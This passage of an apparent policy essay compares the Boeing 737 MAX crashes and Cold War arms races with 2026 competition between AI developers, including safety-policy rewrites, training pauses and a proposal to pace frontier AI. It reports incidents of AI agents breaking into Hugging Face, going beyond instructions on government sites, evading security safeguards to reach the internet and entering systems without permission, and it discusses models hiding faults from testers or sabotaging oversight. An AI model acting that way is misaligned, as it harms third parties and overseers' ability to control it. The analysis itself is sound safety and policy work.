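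The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In December, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In January 2019, Boeing was still asking the FAA to require only the lightest category of training on MCAS. On 10 March, the same kind of failure brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing all 157 people on board.

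### How much the rivalry with Airbus explains

The House committee found that Boeing was under "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the A320neo. It linked this pressure to Boeing's cost-cutting, its determination to keep to the schedule and its refusal to slow production, and said that these endangered passengers in several instances.

Competition is only one of the committee's five themes. The others are faulty assumptions about the design and the pilots, concealment, conflicts of interest among Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, and Boeing's influence over FAA managers. In 2013, one of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA agreed to the plan for describing MCAS. In a draft FAA survey, 49% of the staff who responded believed the agency would not address safety concerns. There were also failures at Lion Air. The day before the crash, another crew regained control of the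 same aircraft by cutting power to the system that MCAS was moving, but the captain left this out of the maintenance log.

Several of these causes are connected. For example, Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training, which gave it a reason to say little about MCAS. But a company without a rival might also have cut costs and misled a weak regulator, and the committee had no such company to compare with Boeing. Airbus faced the same competition, yet its A320neo had no comparable pair of crashes. The report, written by the committee's Democratic staff, draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews, so it is strong evidence of what happened inside Boeing. It is weaker evidence of how much would have been different without Airbus.

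The case closely resembles two of Alder's possible routes to disaster. Boeing put less effort into safety than the design needed, and it dismissed or did too little about warning signs found by its own engineers and test pilots. Boeing was an experienced manufacturer in a heavily regulated industry, and its product's faults were far easier to understand than those of a large AI model. MCAS responded to a false reading as designed, but a misaligned AI might also hide its faults from the people testing it.

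The greatest difference is that the contest continues after a plane crash. Regulators grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, and investigators worked out what had gone wrong. Boeing then planned to connect MCAS to both sensors, stop it from activating repeatedly and recommend simulator training. The grounding and its aftermath cost Boeing billions of dollars (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*), but the company survived to correct the aircraft and compete again. After an AI takeover, no regulator could shut the AI down, and its developer could not replace it with a corrected version.

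A smaller AI disaster might serve as a warning, as the first crash could have done. The FAA knew of 189 deaths and had forecast many more, yet it did not act until there was another crash. This somewhat supports Tan's conclusion that a limited disaster would not stop a race between states, although the second crash did lead to the aircraft being grounded.

### Rivals who were not close behind

The biologists in Hill and Stein's survey hurried because of an imagined rival. Governments have done the same with nuclear weapons, on a much larger scale.

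The United States began the Manhattan Project, its wartime atomic bomb programme, partly because it feared that Germany would build a bomb first. The fear was reasonable, since scientists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938 and the Nobel Prize winner Werner Heisenberg was working for the German government. But according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb was unlikely to succeed. They continued their research without turning it into a large industrial project.

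The Americans did not know this. OSTI's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*, a US government history, says that the project's scientists and administrators firmly believed for most of the war that they were in a race. General Leslie Groves, the project's head, sent an intelligence team, Alsos, to find out how far Germany had got. The team made its first important discovery in November 1944 in Strasbourg, where, according to Big Think, its members read captured physicists' papers. By then, the Americans had spent about two years racing against a programme that was not trying to build a bomb on the scale they feared.

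The United States continued the Manhattan Project after learning that Germany was not close to having a bomb. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the first test took place in July, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan in August. Japan's own atomic research had not got far, as the Allies suspected. The project had begun as a defence against a German bomb, but by then the war with Japan had given it another purpose. An AI programme could change purpose in the same way. If a government learned that its rival was years behind, it might still want superhuman AI for military or economic advantage. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap*, which is named after the project, argues against a national programme of this kind.

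American forecasts were even further from the truth in the missile race of the 1950s, which Emery-Xu and colleagues used as their example. In late 1957, the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have 100 intercontinental missiles by 1960, and Air Force intelligence expected 500. By early 1960, the CIA had cut its forecast for the end of that year to 36. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the Soviet Union had deployed two. Day's *Of myths and missiles* describes a continuing dispute between Air Force analysts, who thought the Soviet Union could have hundreds of missiles, and CIA analysts, who thought it had no more than a dozen, when it had only four.

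Besides the forecasts, the CIA's *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968) blames the impression made by Soviet missile tests and space flights from the summer of 1957, and public comparisons between what the Soviet Union might build and what the United States planned to build. Such comparisons set a guess about the rival against a known plan at home, so any error in the guess looks like a gap. British analysts made more accurate estimates from very similar intelligence, which suggests that the Americans' assumptions were partly at fault. The US Air Force, which operated America's intercontinental missiles and would gain from a larger programme, made the highest estimates.

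Better information ended the dispute over the missile gap. A 1975 CIA history credits spies, intercepted communications and photographs with closing the "information gap" in late 1961. *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961) reported the first positive identification of Soviet launch sites for long-range missiles. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* says the new evidence allowed policymakers to "shift gears".

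A developer of superhuman AI could make the same mistake about a rival's unreleased models. Satellites can photograph a data centre, as they did launch sites, but the images don't show how capable the models inside are. An inspector would have to test the models or examine how the company had trained them. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, better monitoring can even make matters worse when trust is very low, so the experience of 1961 does not guarantee that more information would calm an AI race.

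The nuclear cases are less relevant to leading AI companies, which can use each other's products and so know that their rivals exist and are making progress. They are more relevant to the contest between the United States and China, where it is unclear whether a race to superintelligence exists. Neither case provides a measure of how much less careful competitors became, as Hill and Stein's study does. The extra missiles also did not create the kind of danger an AI takeover would involve, because a missile has no aims of its own.

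### When competitors kept safety standards high

Commercial aviation as a whole shows that competition doesn't have to erode safety. The House committee called the two MAX crashes extraordinary because aviation safety had improved so much over the previous two decades, and airlines and manufacturers had competed throughout that time. The committee did not test what caused the improvement, and better technology must account for some of it, but the MAX investigation shows several ways the industry can reward safety.

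Aviation's most important safeguard is probably that an aircraft may not carry passengers until it is certified. If the regulator does its job, a manufacturer cannot win orders by skipping a test that its rival must complete. Regulators can also keep careless companies out of the market. The European Union banned Lion Air from 2007 to 2016, and the FAA withdrew the licence of the Florida firm that had rebuilt the faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610.

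A crash is also impossible to hide, and official investigators trace its causes. The manufacturer then faces lawsuits and may lose sales while its aircraft are grounded, and airlines can buy from its competitor instead. The company therefore bears some of the cost of the harm to passengers.

These protections failed before the MAX crashes. The FAA had delegated much of its work to Boeing's employees, so the common standard was weaker than it looked. Airlines could see that the MAX saved fuel and needed little training, but they could not see the danger in MCAS. Competition therefore rewarded Boeing for fuel savings and low training needs but did little to promote safety.

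Structural biologists once protected careful work through custom, without a regulator. In the early days of the field, when a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, other teams usually left it to solve the structure. The uncertain part of the work was over, so a second team would have added little except pressure. Hill and Stein report that this custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarce. Researchers now keep their projects secret. Some journals have tried to reduce the reward for hurrying by promising to treat a paper that comes second like one that comes first.

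Regulation of this kind could restrain two AI companies in the same country, if the regulator had enough expertise not to rely on theirs. Restraining companies in different countries is harder. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the United States did. They could do so because it flew in their airspace, but they would have no such control over an American model used internally at an American data centre.

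Liability is likely to work best for harms after which the company is still in business and a court can still judge it. It could make a developer more careful about a model that gives dangerous medical advice, but it can do little to deter a developer from risking a disaster after which nobody could collect damages. Customers can help with faults they notice in use, but they cannot compare the hidden aims of two models or judge a model that neither company has released.

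The biologists' old custom would be the hardest of these arrangements to copy. If Birch agreed to stand aside while Alder spent three months testing, it would give up its chance to win the race. A biologist who stood aside could work on another protein, but Birch may believe that no other project is worth as much as building the first superhuman AI. It would have reason to agree only if it expected to do well after a safe win by Alder, a condition called low enmity in the 2013 race model.

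## What competition has done to safety work at AI companies

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the late stages of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it, as Birch might do for Alder. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

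Promises like this are the best-documented evidence of how rivalry affects the leading AI companies, because the companies publish and date them. They are good evidence of what a company was willing to commit to, but weaker evidence of how carefully its staff work.

In a later statement of its plans, OpenAI still cited the promise as a protection against racing, along with a cap on shareholders' returns meant to discourage it from risking catastrophe for profit. Its chief executive left the promise out of *Our principles*, a new statement dated 26 April 2026 (Altman, 2026). He wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further.

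Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer keep its Charter's promise to step aside. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so the company may not have formally withdrawn the promise. Altman wrote that OpenAI would be open about why its principles changed, but he gave no reason for omitting the promise. There is no sign that OpenAI ever acted on it, so the omission probably changed little in the company's daily safety work.

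### Matching a less careful rival

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) covers models that could help kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It lists the safeguards OpenAI requires for such models, and allows the company to lower them if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's and share information to support its claim that they are stricter. OpenAI says it would stay stricter to avoid a race to the bottom.

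Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause, but the clause makes some sense for misuse. If criminals can already get dangerous help from Birch's model, strict safeguards at Alder will prevent fewer attacks. This reasoning fails for misalignment, because an uncontrolled model at Birch does not make an uncontrolled model at Alder any safer. Yet the clause applies to every risk the framework tracks, including AI that improves itself, which could weaken human control.

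The clause cannot start a decline in standards on its own, since OpenAI may use it only after another company has released a dangerous model with weaker safeguards. But rivals could also influence OpenAI less formally, because when its safety advisers judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they consider the risk other companies' models already create.

In August 2026, OpenAI described changes that made its safeguards stricter. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company expanded its monitoring, which now adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Stronger security also caused "great cost and delays" in its research, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

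OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that the company's model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the higher of the two danger levels in OpenAI's safety framework. In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way, but the September announcement still linked to the 2025 version. OpenAI may have moved too fast because of its rivals, or its researchers may have made progress sooner than they expected.

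### Anthropic no longer promises to hold back alone

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped this promise.

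The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

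Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave Time magazine the same reason. PC Gamer quotes him as saying the company did not think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is the clearest evidence that rivalry has weakened a safety promise, because it comes from the company that made the promise. Anthropic adds that the situation it fears has not yet arisen, which means it changed its policy because of what rivals might do.

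Anthropic still makes some promises about "highly capable" models, but those promises depend on its competitors. It counts a model as highly capable if the model can replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the model is part of a doubling in the pace of AI progress that automated research has plausibly caused.

| Anthropic's competitors | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
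| It has clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all those with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety case | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| At least one is close and lacks strong precautions, or the evidence is unclear | No required delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

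If Alder had adopted this policy, its two-month lead over Birch would probably put it in the last row, unless it had strong evidence that Birch was careful. The required delays therefore apply least in a close race with a careless rival, where the pressure to hurry is likely to be greatest. Even in the first row, a company promises to delay only while it keeps its lead. Similarly, if the stakes are high enough in the 2013 race model, a team can take only as many precautions as its lead allows.

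These promises may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic told US regulators that it had met its threshold for faster AI progress. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The day before, it had judged, though without certainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

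Anthropic can still be more careful than the policy requires. In its log of changes to the policy, the company says it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). In November, it delayed training its next model. That month it also paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

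There are other possible reasons for the February rewrite. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for AI research. If they had, the old policy would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the main risks of misalignment. Anthropic published a report on sabotage risks anyway, but the timing suggests it may have loosened its rules partly because they were about to become demanding.

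Anthropic may also have found the old rules badly designed. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. But he reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes, considers the old strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers to set ambitious goals. Someone could hold that view even if Anthropic had no competitors.

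### Shorter tests and a disputed reorganisation

The best-known report of shortened testing also concerns OpenAI. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company was giving staff and outside testers days to assess new models, when it had previously given them months. It cited eight people familiar with the testing and linked the change to pressure to release models quickly and keep a competitive edge. People who took part in the tests would know how much time they had, but might not know why managers had shortened it.

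OpenAI had another reason for faster tests, which it explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it built automated tests that could keep up. Experts would still carry out slower investigations.

Testing time per model can therefore be misleading. Suppose a company used to release one model a year after 26 weeks of testing, and now releases one every month after two weeks of testing. Each model gets a thirteenth of the time, but the company still does 24 weeks of testing a year. This would be adequate if each model differed only slightly from the last and the tests were quick to run. Two weeks per model would not be enough for Alder, whose engineers need three months to investigate one suspicious model.

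Testing more often can also make the tests worse. Anthropic's 2023 policy required a full round of tests every three months. In October 2024, the company extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had made its teams favor frequent tests over thorough ones. Anthropic's own safety schedule had therefore caused some of the hurry. The company also admitted that some earlier tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model could do.

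In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), published by The Next Web, repeated the report and added that no single team now had a full view of the risks. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams were responsible for areas such as biological risk and cyberattacks. The Next Web admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

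This is good evidence of a reorganisation but weak evidence that safety work suffered, since specialists in separate teams might do it just as well. It is even weaker evidence about the effects of rivalry, because the company reportedly reorganised to streamline itself before selling shares to the public, which it might have wanted to do even without a competitor.

Other evidence from 2026 shows gaps in safety work but not what caused them. OpenAI wrote that, before the Hugging Face incident, it had not monitored all the training and test runs in which models could use tools. In September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude had entered other organisations' real systems without permission during testing. Anthropic had missed one in its first check of about 141,000 test records, and then widened the search to about 481 million. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) described these disclosures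 in *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (2026).

The same article summarises Financial Times interviews with more than 20 AI researchers, investors, academics and policy specialists. Many thought rapid progress and competition were increasing the risk that companies would cut back on safety measures. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said competition pushes companies to cut corners. These are informed opinions, but they include no example of a test that a company skipped because of a rival.

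### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

Companies have also copied each other's safety practices. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its 2025 framework that two of its safety reports parallel Anthropic's. This supports Amodei's account of a "Race to the Top", although Anthropic later gave up the central promise of the policy others had copied.

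In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from most of its customers, saying that the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. It gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Anthropic therefore had a real reason for caution, even if some claims about the model went too far.

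The restriction on models of this class lasted about two months. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The company had used part of its lead to prepare protections, as Aschenbrenner hoped a leading developer would.

Anthropic presumably lost some sales by restricting the model. Amodei writes that the company has "at many points" given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, but he gives no figures. The restriction may also have helped Anthropic work closely with important customers, strengthen its reputation for caution and attract attention to a model that most people could not buy. Its valuation had overtaken OpenAI's by June, so any loss did not stop it from attracting investors.

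Mythos Preview shows that a leading company can delay a release despite strong competition. It is weaker evidence that a company would stop building a dangerous model. Anthropic restricted customers' access but could still use the model in its own research, and in a race to superhuman AI that use may matter more than two months of sales. The danger was also unusually easy to recognise, because Anthropic could show that the model was good at hacking. Alder has only a few strange test results and a disagreement among its engineers.

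### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that some staff at both companies were debating a more lasting restriction, which would keep future frontier models inside the companies. It also reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. According to Axios, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

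Employees can see problems that outsiders cannot, but "many" employees could still be a small part of a large workforce. The companies' responses partly support the report. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

An internal model is harder for criminals to misuse, and competitors have less opportunity to copy it. But a misaligned model may be most dangerous inside the company. In its scaling policy, Anthropic expects near-term sabotage risk to come mainly from AI systems that large AI companies use extensively themselves. Such systems could interfere with the training of their successors and with the evidence people use to judge whether they are safe. Internal tools may also have fewer restrictions than customer products.

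Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) applies this reasoning to the company's own models. It considers known misalignment, and misalignment that appears only in certain situations, less likely to cause catastrophic harm through customers' use than through internal use. The break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, so not selling the model would not have prevented it. OpenAI has since written that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

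Keeping models internal also hides a company's progress from its rivals. If Alder releases nothing for six months, Birch cannot tell whether Alder has stopped or is using a much better model to build the next one. Fudenberg and Koh's models suggest that this uncertainty makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. Birch might also cut its own testing to catch up, even if Alder has no better model.

A policy of keeping models internal could turn a visible race to release products into a hidden race to automate research. The companies would lose revenue, and customers and outside researchers could no longer find faults that the developer had missed. Takeover risk depends less on whether a company releases a model than on what the company lets it do and whether anyone would notice if it misbehaved.

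### No company without a rival to compare

All the leading AI developers have rivals, so none can serve as a comparison group like the publicly funded biologists in Hill and Stein's study, who had less to gain from being first. Nobody can observe how long OpenAI would have tested its models, or what Anthropic would have promised, if the other company did not exist.

Suppose Alder cuts its testing from eight weeks to three. Its directors may have heard that Birch is about to launch, or they may want more revenue before the next report to shareholders. Or a manager may have decided that the last five weeks of tests never find anything. An outsider would see the same cut in each case, and Alder's engineers might know only that their deadline had moved.

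Financial pressure is especially hard to separate from competition. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission when it restructured as a for-profit company. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November 2026, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Investors would want a return on that money even from a monopoly. But the companies need so much money partly because their rivals are also buying chips and hiring researchers, so some of the financial pressure comes from competition.

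Anthropic's explanation of why it changed its policy is useful evidence because the company has direct knowledge of its reasons, but it is not conclusive. Anthropic also has a reason to emphasise competition, because "we would be at a disadvantage if we stopped alone" sounds better than "we did not want to lose the revenue". Both explanations could be true, and people who already want to continue may find the argument about rivals more convincing as a result.

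The public record is also selective. A company has good reason to announce that it has withheld a model, while employees and journalists are more likely to draw attention to rushed tests. Few people hear about a test that takes as long as it should. Counting the known cases is therefore a poor way to estimate how often competition makes companies less careful.

Internal records, like those the House committee used to investigate Boeing, could provide a better answer. An investigator could compare each test's planned and actual length with the dates of rivals' releases. If tests regularly ran shorter than planned after a rival announced a new model, but not before investor payments or financial reports were due, competition would be the likelier cause.

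## What happened when rival companies tried to slow down

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their own work in the second half of 2026, and in September the leaders of several rival companies called for the whole industry to slow down. This is the closest the industry has come to a real test of whether developers of superhuman AI can hold back while they compete. Each company could see what the other announced and respond to it, as Alder and Birch can from one month to the next.

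### OpenAI's two pauses

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest model it intended to release. Some of the work had resumed by 19 August, but the largest planned run was still on hold, according to Liu's report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026). Staff were using smaller runs to study how the model behaved and to test safeguards. Altman still expected to release a new model soon, but said the pause would affect later ones. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading laboratory slowing a model's development over concerns about cyberattacks.

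OpenAI released the model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Three days later it published figures on its research, which Constantin (2026) describes in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*. Astra's computing power had fallen by 59.2%, while that of other models had risen by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the cut. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the total computing power and that the total fell by only about 2%. A rival that could see only the total would hardly have noticed a slowdown. The change may still have reduced the danger if Astra was the model most likely to cause another break-in.

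Meanwhile, the research that leads to Astra's successors was speeding up. OpenAI's researchers were getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day they worked themselves, and by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI added that this did not mean it should necessarily pursue rapid recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human guidance. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI admitted it did not yet know how to get all the way there safely.

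OpenAI's chief scientist argued for a slowdown on the same day. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. He said OpenAI would hold back on its own when necessary, but that wider measures were needed. Mowshowitz (2026), in a blogger's commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, takes these measures to include international coordination and enforceable safety standards.

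Pachocki also thought the best reason to continue was to build defences against other people's dangerous AI. Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), a Chinese commentary, objects that a company cannot both insist on being the fastest and ask everyone to slow down, because it can do only the first on its own. In a game of trust, a company can consistently hold both positions, but it changes little until its rivals act.

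In late September, OpenAI stopped training its latest models again. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching government websites. In one case, they found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, attributed the pause instead to an internal model that evaded security safeguards to reach the internet. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future.

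OpenAI was falling behind commercially when it first paused. Its revenue from April to June was $6.7 billion, compared with more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic, and Liu reports that some OpenAI shareholders were disappointed. Competition evidently does not prevent a company from pausing for a few weeks. But both pauses followed incidents that OpenAI could not dismiss, and Alder has had no such incidents.

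### Amodei's plan and the White House accord

Some AI company employees supported an industry-wide slowdown before their leaders took up the idea. In July, employees signed an open letter asking the US government to pace AI development, and Constantin reports that Pachocki was among them. In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon left the industry because he feared that companies were racing to build self-improving systems nobody could control. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes his estimate that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

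Amodei made his own proposal on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when a widely signed open letter called for one. Models could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own then, so studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can now see in current models what can go wrong, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

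He gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, where more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of such agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not regard the problem as OpenAI's alone, because similar but less serious incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

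The plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify it. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The other two, which are the steps that would slow AI down, depend on competitors or governments.

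Two days later, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the leaders of some of the largest AI companies had added their support, but President Trump had not. Condon reports that Trump agreed with President Xi in September to share information about AI dangers, but then said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and intended to stay there.

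The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Amodei writes that it encourages industry-wide steps like the embedded evaluators in his plan. The accord has no legal force, so a company that signed it could stop complying without penalty. It also does not limit the speed of development, so it does not slow the race in Gan's model.

### Why a joint slowdown could be illegal

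On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders formed an unlawful agreement between competitors by publicly supporting slower development, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026).

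US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If four carmakers agreed to build fewer cars, buyers would pay more or go without, and courts would normally rule the deal illegal. An agreement to improve AI models more slowly looks similar to a subscriber, because it delays a better product that competition would have supplied sooner.

A good motive may not be a sufficient defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The US Supreme Court rejected the argument. If competition is dangerous in some industry, it is up to Congress, not the competitors, to make an exception.

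The subscribers must still prove that there was an agreement. Companies may respond independently to the same danger, and executives may ask the government for regulation. An offer to slow down if a rival does the same comes much closer to an agreement. This is a problem for AI safety, because the kind of promise that carries the most legal risk is also the kind that would do most to stabilise a slowdown. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, restraint lasts because each firm's speed depends on the other's.

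A law that limited every company equally would avoid the problem, because companies would not need a private agreement. Common safety standards are also easier to defend than a direct limit on progress. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks and acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging". Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

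### Anthropic's delay of six weeks

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Anthropic wanted the time to improve security and alignment. Incidents prompted OpenAI's two pauses, but Amodei said that none had prompted Anthropic's delay.

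The AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The effect can be this small because most of the work continues. Anthropic carries on with smaller-scale research, its existing models still write code and help with experiments, and chips reserved for the new model can do other work in the meantime. For example, if the new model would have made research 6% faster, going without it for 42 days sets research back by about two and a half days. The numbers in this example are illustrative and are not the forecasters' own.

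The estimate measures how the delay affects when dangerous AI arrives, so it is little help in judging whether the new model will be safer. Six weeks of better security could matter a great deal if it kept the model from being stolen or from escaping during training. But a delay at one company gives alignment researchers elsewhere little extra time.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it to make later models more capable. Lotz reports that Amodei sees this experiment as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. If each generation had to wait 14 days before helping to build the next, there could be no more than 26 generations a year, however fast they worked. The rule restricts much less at today's pace. A company that trained a frontier model every two months would keep each one out of capability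 research for about a quarter of those two months, and could keep using the previous model until then.

Moving computing power away from capability research would have a larger effect. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, AI Futures Project, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their chips and have an independent auditor check the figures. In its example, capability research falls from 64% of a company's computing power to 19%, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

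In the summer, OpenAI moved computing power from one model to others. This plan would instead move it out of capability research altogether and give customers more of it, which would reduce the loss of income. Larsen and Dean still think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use that time to negotiate a more durable agreement, such as Plan A.

### A limit on capability needs a yardstick

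In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complained in November that nobody knew what pacing would mean, so opponents could accuse supporters of wanting things they did not want, and supporters could promise benefits that no actual policy would deliver.

OpenAI offered one definition on the day Amodei announced the delay. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits are meant to rise because OpenAI still considers it imperative to build smarter AI.

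Suppose Alder and Birch agree that neither will build AI "much smarter than people". Alder's new model is better than any mathematician but plans badly, and Alder decides it is within the limit. Birch disagrees and starts training a stronger one. Without a measurement that both accept, either company could wrongly suspect the other of cheating, or could cheat and claim that it had interpreted the agreement differently. Pachocki writes that machine intelligence is not directly comparable with human intelligence, and that it is becoming harder to tell exactly how capable a model is.

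Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Pachocki nevertheless suggested a yardstick, called perplexity. It measures how well a model predicts text. At each point, the model assigns a probability to the word, or part of a word, that actually comes next. If a text has *N* such pieces, with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_N)^(−1/*N*).

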